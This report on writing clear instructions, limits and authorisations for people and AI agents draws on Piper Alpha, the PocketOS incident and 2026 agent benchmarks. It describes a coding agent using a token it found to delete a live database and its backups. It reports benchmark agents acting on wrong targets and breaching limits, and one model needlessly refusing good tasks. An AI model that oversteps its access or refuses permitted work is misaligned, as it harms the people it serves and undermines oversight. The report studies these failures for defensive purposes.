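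When a caution appears matters even more if the hazard involves a time limit. In another of the guide's examples, a generator may be damaged if it runs below 700 rpm for more than 10 minutes with a certain regulator on. An operator who reads this partway through a slow run doesn't know how much of the 10 minutes is left. The caution has to come before the run, and the step after it should tell the operator to write down the starting time.

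The guide cites an industry study that attributed a quarter of "human performance events" to a failure to provide proper warnings and cautions. It doesn't name the study, and the failure could mean that warnings were missing or that they were badly written, so the figure is a poor argument for adding more. The guide also tells writers not to overuse warnings and to leave out generic precautions inherent in the task. If a box about gloves and goggles precedes each of 30 steps, the technician learns that the boxes contain nothing new and may skip the one about trapped pressure. Similarly, if every line of an agent's instructions begins with "IMPORTANT", the word no longer shows which lines matter most. A warning is probably worth including if a competent person or agent could act differently after reading it.

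### Limits and stop conditions

Warnings describe a danger, operating limits define how far the executor may go, and stop conditions define when to give up.

| Type of statement | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Describes a danger to people | "The cover can fly off and kill you." |
| Caution | Describes possible damage to equipment or product | "Pump P-2 can seize above 80 °C." |
| Note | Gives information that helps with the work | "Gauge G-3 is behind the strainer." |
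| Operating limit | Sets a boundary for the work | "Keep pump P-2 at or below 80 °C." |
| Stop condition | Ends or suspends the work when something happens | "IF pump P-2 reaches 73 °C, THEN switch it off and call the shift supervisor." |

A limit needs a number. The guide's sample limitation is that taking a standby generator out of service while the plant is producing power "may exceed" a safety requirement, but it doesn't give the time allowed. A worker who needs the generator out of service for an hour can't tell whether that is too long. Writers also can't count on an executor to infer an unstated limit (the next section has figures for AI agents).

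The stop condition has to come before the limit, because stopping takes time. Let L be the limit, r the fastest rate at which the reading can rise, t the time it takes to notice and react, and e the largest amount by which the instrument can read low. The executor should stop at:

s = L − (r × t) − e

If the pump's temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute, the technician needs 3 minutes to notice and switch it off, and the thermometer can read 1 °C low, the stop condition for an 80 °C limit is 80 − 6 − 1 = 73 °C. The same reasoning applies to spending limits. If an agent may spend $200 and its harness checks the total only between batches that cost up to $15 each, the instruction should be "Start no new batch once you have spent more than $185."

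"Stop" can be ambiguous, since it may mean stopping the machine or only stopping work on it. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous. An agent that abandons a database move may leave half the orders on each server. A stop condition should therefore state what triggers it, what state to leave the system in, whom to tell and who may restart the work.

The guide's sample procedure covers most of this. A health physicist, a radiation safety specialist, checks a sealed can for contamination and escaping gas against two numerical limits. If the can exceeds either limit, the worker stops and contacts the supervisor immediately. Otherwise, the can may leave the room only after the health physicist has cleared it. The sample leaves out where the worker should put a can that fails. If the executor may cross a limit in an emergency, the text should also state who decides whether to cross it.

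### What an authorisation contains

A technician can know the method and the hazards and still not have permission to do the job. In the compressor instruction, "You may stop the compressor for up to one hour" was an incomplete authorisation because it left unclear whether a colleague could do the work instead, and whether the supervisor had to agree again if the job was postponed to the next day.

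Software developers have had to make such questions precise, because a computer needs an exact rule for each request. In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to attribute-based access control. In this method, software checks the attributes of the subject (who is asking), the object (what they want to use) and the environment (conditions such as the time or place). It then applies a rule to decide whether the subject may perform the requested operation, such as reading or deleting, on the object under those conditions.

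An authorisation has to make clear which person may take which action on which object. "Anna and Ben may read and edit the rota and the payroll" grants 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 permissions. The writer may have meant only two of them: that Anna may edit the rota and that Ben may read the payroll. Writing one sentence for each intended permission avoids granting the other six by accident.

A written authorisation needs seven elements, five of which correspond to NIST's four parts. The example is for an agent that must delete an old database after someone has copied it to a new server.

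| Element | Example | Part of NIST's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Agent archive-1 | Subject |
| Which action | Delete | Operation |
| On which object | Database "orders" on server db-03 | Object |
| In what environment | While server db-03 is disconnected from the website | Environment |
| From when to when | 01:00 to 04:00 UTC on 6 December 2026 | Environment |
| Who may extend or revoke it | Only the database administrator may extend it. The administrator or the duty engineer may cancel it at any time | None: concerns changes to the rule |
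| Whether the executor may pass it on | Agent archive-1 may not pass this task on | None: concerns changes to the rule |

More people should be able to cancel an authorisation than to extend it, because a needless cancellation usually only delays the work. Stating that no reply means the request is refused also helps, because an agent that asks for another hour at 03:55 and hears nothing may otherwise take the silence as consent.

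If a test slips to a later shift, the U.S. Department of Energy guide calls for fresh signatures, with dates and times, from the shift manager, the control room operator and the shift technical engineer. The guide doesn't give a reason, but by then other work may have started nearby and different people will be in charge. The guide also has the worker obtain all the general approvals before touching any equipment. Approval for a single step goes beside that step.

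The delegator still has to set a default for actions that the instructions don't mention. A more practical default than "Anything not listed is forbidden" is to allow reading but restrict changes: "You may read anything on server db-03. You may delete only database 'orders'. Ask before you make any other change." Forbidding everything not listed would stop the agent from even listing the databases on the server to find the right one.

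### Permits to work and hold points

For most jobs, permission can be one line in the instruction, but welding, entering a tank or cutting into a pipe that carries hazardous substances may need a permit to work. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the permit as a formal system that states exactly what work will be done, when, and which parts are safe. A responsible person assesses the job and checks safety at each stage, and the workers sign to show they understand the risks and precautions.

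A permit also lets teams know about each other's work. A welder and a painter may each have a safe method, but paint fumes can catch fire if the two work in the same room. HSE therefore recommends linking related permits and displaying them so that staff can check which equipment is isolated or under repair. It also recommends considering how much of the permit to give to routine information, such as protective clothing, and how much to facts about the particular job.

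HSE stresses that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. Its *Permit to Work Systems* lists failures including wrong information on the form, unrecognised hazards, workers not following the permit's terms, and unauthorised staff performing permit functions. Better wording could help with some of these, but someone also has to visit the site and check.

After a permit has allowed a job to start, a hold point can pause it partway through. In the Department of Energy's example, a worker tightens bolts to 90 foot-pounds, and work can't continue until a quality inspector has signed. The example doesn't specify whether the inspector has to watch the tightening or measure the bolts afterwards. A fuller version would be: "Hold point: the quality inspector measures all eight bolts. Do not start step 4 until the inspector has signed here."

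When an AI agent's harness holds a command for approval, the approver needs enough information to judge the request. "Approve command 14?" makes it easy to approve without checking. A better prompt is "Delete database 'orders' from db-03? Both servers have 48 tables and 1,204,311 rows", because it includes details the administrator can check.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Most of the physical evidence sank, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry relied mainly on witnesses, and its 1990 report could only identify the most likely cause.

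The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that is mostly propane. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, explain that workers had isolated pump A to repair its motor coupling but had not started the repair. Under a separate permit, others had removed pump A's pressure relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high. They had almost certainly covered the opening with a metal plate called a blind flange, but nobody had tested it for leaks. The opening was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away.

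The valve job was unfinished at the end of the shift. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), the supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the job's status. At the shift handover, staff discussed the pump repair but not the valve job, which nobody had recorded in the control room log or the maintenance log.

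Pump B stopped at about 21:45, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that the repair planned for pump A was not especially serious and had not begun, so they could reasonably consider starting pump A instead. The inquiry believed they tried to, and that condensate leaked from the loose flange. As little as 30 kg, escaping over 30 seconds, could have caused the first explosion at about 22:00.

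The permits for the pump and the valve did not refer to each other. Macleod and Richardson write that suspended permits were in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not by location. The Center for Chemical Process Safety thinks one of the two permits was probably in the control room. In either case, an operator had no single place to check for all the unfinished work on pump A.

Each permit may have described its own job well enough. The fault was in how they defined the object. The valve permit concerned a valve, but the removal of that valve made it dangerous to start a pump on another floor. A better pump permit might have read:

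> Permit 41: Replace the motor coupling on pump A. The relief valve for pump A is missing (related permit 42). Nobody may start pump A until the shift supervisor has closed permits 41 and 42.

This would have put the missing valve on the form for the job the operators already knew about. It was still far from certain that anyone would have filled in the form properly. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign off permits together. But sign-off coincided with the operators' handover, so maintenance staff habitually signed the permit and left it for them.

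Lord Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that staff neither followed it nor had proper training in it, and that nobody monitored it. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported the inquiry's criticism that managers had taken a lack of complaints as a sign that the system was working. But they had evidence of faults in both the permits and the handovers from an accident that killed a rigger ten months earlier.

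HSE divides a good handover into preparation by the outgoing shift, an exchange of information, and cross-checking by the incoming shift. Cross-checking matters because the outgoing shift may not know what it has left out. If the incoming operators had asked for every open permit that affected pump A, they might have learned about the valve.

A physical barrier would not have depended on anyone's memory. To bring pump A back, the operators only needed to restore its electricity and reconnect the air supply to its suction and discharge valves, which nobody had locked shut. If the team working on the relief valve had locked them and kept the key, the operators would have had to find that team before starting the pump.

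The restart helps explain the first explosion, but other factors help explain why so many people died. The platform's fire pumps were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could get through the smoke and flames to start the pumps. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil, which fed the fire, and several large gas pipelines burst.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

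The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

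To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one command to Railway, which ran it without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held the live data, and its backups.

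The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing data from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later did so, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

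The two companies disagree about some of the details. Crane wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

They also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. This token had the widest access available, and he admits that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where the holder can act but not which actions they can take. A token limited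 to the staging environment should have protected the live data, but PocketOS might not have been able to get one that could only manage domains.

### Were the written rules clear enough?

Crane reports that the agent already had written rules from Cursor and PocketOS. When he asked it to explain itself, it quoted one rule against guessing and another against running destructive commands that the user had not explicitly requested.

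The second rule was narrower than it sounds. As the agent quoted it, the rule covers "destructive/irreversible git commands", and git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume on Railway is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. Most people would see that it was also meant to prevent other irreversible damage, but the agent had to infer this. The instruction "Do not delete anything unless I have approved that exact item" would have covered the volume.

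The rule against guessing applied, but it is hard to follow because someone who wrongly believes that a volume is used only for testing may not realise they are guessing. A rule with an observable check is easier to follow: "Before you change a volume, look up which environments use it. If any of them is not 'staging', stop and tell me."

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. A language model can use the earlier commands and rules in its input, but when asked for its reasons, it generates a new answer, which may not match what produced the action. Crane's question also came after the damage was obvious, which may have encouraged a confession. Futurism considered his account not wholly reliable because it relied so heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. The deletion command, which Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce, is much better evidence, though it establishes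 only what the agent did and not why.

### What the text permits and what the credentials allow

Nobody had told the agent to delete a volume, but its token let it do so. The limits stated in an instruction can differ from those set by the credentials of the person or agent carrying it out. A person's credentials include keys, badges and passwords.

| | Credentials allow the action | Credentials block the action |
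|---|---|---|
| **The text permits it** | The work can go ahead | The executor cannot finish, and may look for another way |
| **The text does not permit it** | Only the executor's judgement prevents it | The executor would have to get around a barrier |

The PocketOS agent seems to have started in the top right, with a permitted task but credentials that didn't work. It then found a token that moved it to the bottom left. The operators on Piper Alpha were also in the bottom left, because they had the access they needed to start a pump under maintenance but no permission to do so.

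The top right deserves more attention in instructions than it usually gets. An executor who can't log in or finds a door locked has to do something next, and a diligent one will try to solve the problem. The instruction should therefore name the credentials and cover what to do if they fail. For PocketOS it might have been:

> Fix the login error in the staging environment. Use only the token in the file "staging.env". If that token does not work, stop and tell me. Do not look for another token, and do not use one that you happen to find. Do not delete a volume, database or backup unless I have approved that exact item in writing.

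Even an instruction this clear might fail. Crane concluded from the deletion that an agent's written rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

The delegator should therefore match the executor's credentials to the written instructions as closely as possible. An executor who only needs the staging environment should have a token that works only there, and should not be able to reach other tokens. Hackread quotes a security firm's chief executive asking why anyone gave an agent credentials for live data. By Crane's account, nobody did so deliberately, since the agent found the token in a file. Checking only the credentials handed to the agent would have missed that token.

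Actions that have to remain possible need another kind of protection. After the incident, Railway added a 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes permanent. Its website already had such a delay, but the route the agent used did not. Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests making the user type the name of the volume, but an agent can do that easily. He also suggests approval by text message or email, which works better as long as the agent can't read those messages.

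However, credentials can't replace written instructions. An agent that has to delete old test volumes needs a token that can delete volumes, but the token doesn't identify which ones are old. Tighter access also delays people and agents whenever they need something that nobody foresaw. A delegator might accept that delay for live customer data but not for a test folder that anyone can rebuild in a minute.

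### Authority in a chain of agents

Authority becomes harder to control when the executor hands part of the work to someone else. Suppose a manager tells agent A to remove old test customers, but not to touch the database "billing-live". Agent A asks agent B to find and remove customers who have been inactive for a year. Agent B tells agent C to "delete all inactive customers". Each message looks like a reasonable summary of the one before, but the instruction to C omits the ban on touching "billing-live".

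*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegation chains whose members may be people or AI agents. The paper does not test a working system. It defines delegation as splitting up a task while also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear roles, boundaries and intent.

In research on organisations, a person's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without question. "Intelligent AI Delegation" argues that this zone is wide for AI agents, because current models comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass down the whole chain unexamined. The paper proposes that agents should notice when a request is technically allowed but unclear in its context, and then challenge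 the delegator or ask a human to check.

This would probably help if agents could do it reliably, but C has little reason to question "delete all inactive customers", because the order is clear and nothing in it shows that a ban was left out. An agent that questioned every clear order would be too slow to be useful.

Tomašev and colleagues also discuss the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a large difference in experience or rank between two people who work together. A captain may leave out something that a junior pilot doesn't know, and the junior pilot may not dare to object. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems between AI agents, partly because models tend to go along with what they are told. Yet they recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks such as deleting a database. A steeper gradient may make it clearer who is in charge, but by their own account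 it could also discourage the executor from pointing out a mistake. Anyone who uses one should give the executor an explicit right to refuse and report.

A simpler safeguard is to pass on the original limits word for word. If each handover has a 10% chance of losing a given limit (an invented figure), its chance of surviving three handovers is 0.9³, or about 73%. If A and B pass on the manager's original text with the task, agent C can read the ban on "billing-live" even if they summarise the rest badly.

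Permissions should also never grow on the way down. If P_A is the set of actions that agent A may take, and likewise for B and C, then:

P_C ⊆ P_B ⊆ P_A

Agent B can add restrictions for C, but it can't remove any or grant permissions it lacks. It also can't approve a step that the manager reserved for a human. The harness should enforce this by giving C a token with no more access than B's. Otherwise C might find a more powerful one, as the PocketOS agent did.

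Cancelling permission must also take effect down the whole chain. If the manager tells agent A to stop, agent C may keep deleting customer records until the message reaches it. Tokens that expire after a few minutes limit the damage, because C must then request a new one, which the system can refuse.

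## What do AI agents do when part of an instruction is missing?

In the chain of agents that removed test customers, agent C never received the ban on touching "billing-live", and nothing in its instructions showed that a ban was missing. An agent with incomplete instructions can ask about the gap, stop work or guess. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often agents do each, mostly by taking complete instructions and removing one part or making it vague.

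### Missing goals, context and limits

The largest of these experiments is AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computing and office tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report, and wrote seven versions of each. One version had full instructions. In the other six, either the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

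Each run received two marks. It counted as complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if the agent broke none of the limits in the full instructions. A run was successful only if it was both complete and compliant.

| Version of the instructions | Completed (%) | Compliant (%) | Successful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
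| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing limits | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The low completion rates for ambiguous and missing goals partly reflect how the test was designed. In one task, the full request was to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal only named the file and listed some prohibited actions. No competent person could reliably work out from either version that the delegator wanted a line count. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask still failed to complete the task.

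However, many agents stopped without asking. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one model, GLM-5.3, in the Codex harness. When the goal was missing, 112 of its 141 runs ended incomplete but within the limits. The agent had asked for information in 55 of these runs but not in the other 57.

Agents with ambiguous context also used about 69% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, than agents with full instructions. They probably used many of these tokens to find and compare possible data sources.

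A model that does well with full instructions may do poorly with incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate with full instructions but came fourth when part of the instruction was ambiguous or missing. A single success is weak evidence that an instruction is clear. When the goal was ambiguous, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.7% of cases, but all three times in only 10.8%.

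### Limits that the agents never received

When the instructions left out the limits (the last row of the table), agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs finished a task without breaking a limit. Huang and colleagues marked the agents against limits that the instructions no longer contained, so this result doesn't show disobedience. The 4.7% is how often agents avoided forbidden actions without being told they were forbidden, whether because they were cautious, asked questions or didn't get far enough to take them.

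Some instructions also encouraged agents to break the missing rules. In one task, the agent had to find times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full instructions banned it from opening a "validation packet", and the description of the tool that opened the packet warned that it exposed credentials and was not needed. The version with missing limits removed both the ban and the warning, and told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet was doing what the text suggested and could hardly have known what was inside. The guidance for constructing the tasks allowed such encouragement, so other tasks may contain it too.

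The 4.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent will do harm when a delegator forgets to state a limit. No people took the same test, and people might well have opened the packet too. The 98.7% in the first row is more useful to a writer, because it shows these agents nearly always kept to limits stated in both the request and the tool descriptions.

### Unclear targets

AM-Bench doesn't separate an unclear target from other missing context. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a test called UnderSpecBench. It has 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each task simplifies an operation from a documented incident, security flaw or tool.

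Ji and colleagues varied three features of each instruction: how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This produced 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The features correspond to the operation, object and environment in NIST's model of authorisation. The clearest instructions named a unique target, while less certain ones used phrases such as "the old one" that matched several objects.

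The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems and could run commands without approval. A program compared the system before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent changed only the intended object and did no more than the task required.

Agents often acted even when the target was unclear, doing so in 59.5% of runs with the least clear targets, compared with 70.9% with the clearest. Among the runs in which they acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% with the clearest targets to 8.6% with the least clear, and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague wording about the intended action reduced safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it, but even an agent with good judgement about deletion can't use that judgement to work out which of three databases is "the old one".

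Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that took the stakes into account should have acted noticeably less often on shared or live systems, even though these averages include instructions with clear targets, where acting may be right.

According to the paper's summary, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, by acting on the wrong object or doing more than the task needed. That range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, it is 27.0–46.3%. The difference matters when comparing agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But Haiku acted in only 48% of its runs and DeepSeek in 83%, so they overstepped in 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs, respectively. DeepSeek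 also succeeded safely more often, in 36.8% of all runs compared with 21.4% for Haiku.

Neither range predicts an everyday accident rate, because 31 of the 32 versions of each instruction differed from the fully explicit one. The results support naming the target before refining the rest of the instruction, and suggest taking extra care with shared settings. Agents went too far in 59.8% of runs on tasks involving deployment and network traffic, and in 77.2% of those involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for the other kinds of task. Someone who asks an agent to silence one alert should therefore also tell it to leave every other alert on.

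### Ambiguous verbs and late questions

An instruction with a precise target is still ambiguous if its verb allows two actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail, such as an ambiguous verb or a missing tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%.

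Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have questioned or refused.

Liu and colleagues describe requests with verbs that have more than one practical meaning. "Finalize" could mean saving something or sending it. "Reconcile" could mean reporting differences between records or ordering goods to correct them. "Clear", a word that also worried Matzen, could mean archiving, deleting, publishing or marking as resolved. None of the models in these examples pointed out the ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean "save", which was harmless, but Liu and colleagues call such outcomes "safety-by-luck".

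These examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. Across all ambiguous actions, GLM-5 got 53.3% of pairs right and GPT-5.5 got 33.3%. A writer can avoid the problem by describing the result: "Save the report as a draft. Do not send it."

Agents may also raise a problem too late. In one task, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing this out. In other tasks, the problem appeared only during the work, such as when two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the tool output that revealed the problem but carried on. For irreversible work, the instruction should require the agent to resolve its questions first: "Reserve a seat on the next flight. WHEN the airline has confirmed the new seat, THEN cancel the old one."

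### Why agents rarely ask about missing limits

Huang and colleagues counted how often agents asked for information or permission. To estimate what would have happened if someone had answered, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions.

| Version | Runs with a question (%) | Success without answers (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
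|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous limits | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing limits | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. Pu and colleagues likewise found that a deleted detail can be easier to notice than a vague phrase. The estimates are optimistic because they assume that the answer to an agent's question supplies everything missing, and they ignore any limits the agent broke before asking.

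Agents asked the fewest questions when limits were missing. Ji and colleagues offer an explanation based on their own test, in which agents asked more often as the target became less certain. An agent that finds three servers can ask which one the user means, but greater potential damage doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

The form of a command may also contribute. A command to delete a database has to include a name, so the agent must get one from somewhere. But the command has no place to list databases that the agent must leave alone, so it runs without that information. Similarly, nothing in the kitchen would show that one of the neighbour's cats must not eat before an operation the next morning.

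Results from LHAW, the set of altered tasks described at the start of the report, fit this explanation. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions. In one group of tasks, removing a "constraint" reduced Claude Opus 4.5's success to 36.7%, and letting it ask questions raised that to 77.5%. The constraints in LHAW are mostly details the agent needs to get a correct result, such as whether "top customers" means those who spend the most or those who order most often. The limits in AM-Bench, by contrast, are mostly bans, and an agent can finish the job without knowing about them. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly.

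A delegator therefore can't rely on an agent's questions to reveal a ban the delegator forgot to state. The instruction has to include the ban, or the agent's credentials have to enforce it.

### How much can answers recover?

In LHAW, a simulated user answered the models' questions during the work, so the figures are measurements rather than estimates. Five models had three attempts at each of 100 altered tasks from a collection called MCP-Atlas. Without asking questions, they succeeded at least once on 39% to 47% of the tasks. This rose to 65% to 78% when they could ask, and was 87% to 100% with the original instructions.

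Pu and colleagues chose half of the altered versions because agents failed every trial without the missing information, which partly explains the size of the initial drop. The recovery is more informative. Answers to the agents' questions helped a great deal but didn't fully replace a good instruction, partly because the questions were poor. The most common fault was combining several questions into one.

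The benefit of asking also depended on the type of task. On tasks from a simulated software company, asking added only about 4 to 7 percentage points. On programming tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it scored with the original instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts at the same tasks, and its score did not improve overall.

### What makes an agent ask?

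How often an agent asks for clarification depends on the combination of model and harness. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, but they did not test this.

In AM-Bench, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked more often in NullClaw than in OpenClaw (47.3% of runs compared with 3.0%), but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often (10.5% compared with 19.4%).

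Telling an agent to interrupt only for important matters can also make it ask fewer questions and make those questions less useful. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was working on other things but available, and in others that the user was very busy and the model should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the busy user, the number of questions fell from 241 to 124 over 300 runs, and asking them raised the average progress score by 16.7 percentage points instead of 23.8.

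People hold back questions too, and some of their reasons are similar. The crew on Deepwater Horizon had an explanation for the strange reading, so they may have seen nothing to ask about. A steep authority gradient can keep a junior pilot silent. An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can still ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy.

More questions are not always better. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of asking. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

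p × L > q

Suppose it would take 1,200 minutes to repair the damage from deleting the wrong database, and five minutes for the administrator to answer a question. The agent should ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.4%. If a wrong guess about the title of a draft would take ten minutes to correct, the agent should ask only if the chance is above 50%.

Agents don't seem to weigh L this way. Potential damage had only a weak effect in UnderSpecBench, and Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. The delegator usually knows the stakes better than the agent and can turn them into a rule: "IF more than one database matches, THEN ask me before you delete anything."

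A general instruction to ask when unsure is less reliable. Liu and colleagues tried two versions. The milder one allowed the agent to ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. The stricter one listed checks to make before acting and required the agent to refuse or ask if any failed. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | No added text | Permission to ask | Order to ask or refuse |
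|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1 | 55.6 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 51.2 |

The added text helped the two models that had been too quick to act. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the stricter text it needlessly refused or questioned 40.7% of good tasks, up from 18.8%. Even without the text, it sometimes asked for things it didn't need. In one task, the request included the order number, but the model still asked for the customer's account number before acting.

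Needless questions also create a safety risk, because a user who has answered ten of them may approve the eleventh without reading it. Another approach is to have software check for gaps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, as summarised by Liu and colleagues, propose a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the instructions, evidence or authority for it are insufficient. The agent would then have to ask, check further or hand the task over.

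### Do newer models do better?

None of these tests includes the leading public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

| Test | Published | Models |
|---|---|---|
| LHAW (Pu and colleagues) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash |
| UnderSpecBench (Ji and colleagues) | July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini, DeepSeek-v4 |
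| AgentAbstain (Liu and colleagues) | July 2026 | 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AM-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GLM-5.3 |

The UnderSpecBench figures are probably the least representative of current models, since two of the three models tested are small, cheap versions. Stronger models may be better at finding out which object a user means, but not necessarily at knowing when to stop. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5 correctly held back on 70.1% of the tasks that it should have questioned or refused, while the newer GPT-5.5 did so on only 61.2%, although it was better at carrying out tasks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash, at 65.2% compared with 44.0%. A missing ban should also remain a problem for better models when nothing the agent can look up reveals the ban.

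### Agents that instruct other agents

AI agents can write poor instructions as easily as people can. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search at the same time. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

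Each subagent interpreted its own instruction reasonably. The instructions didn't divide up the topic, but this only became visible when someone compared the subagents' work. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. This list covers much of a full specification but has no separate item for hazards, perhaps because searching the web rarely causes damage. Instructions for a subagent that can delete files would need one.

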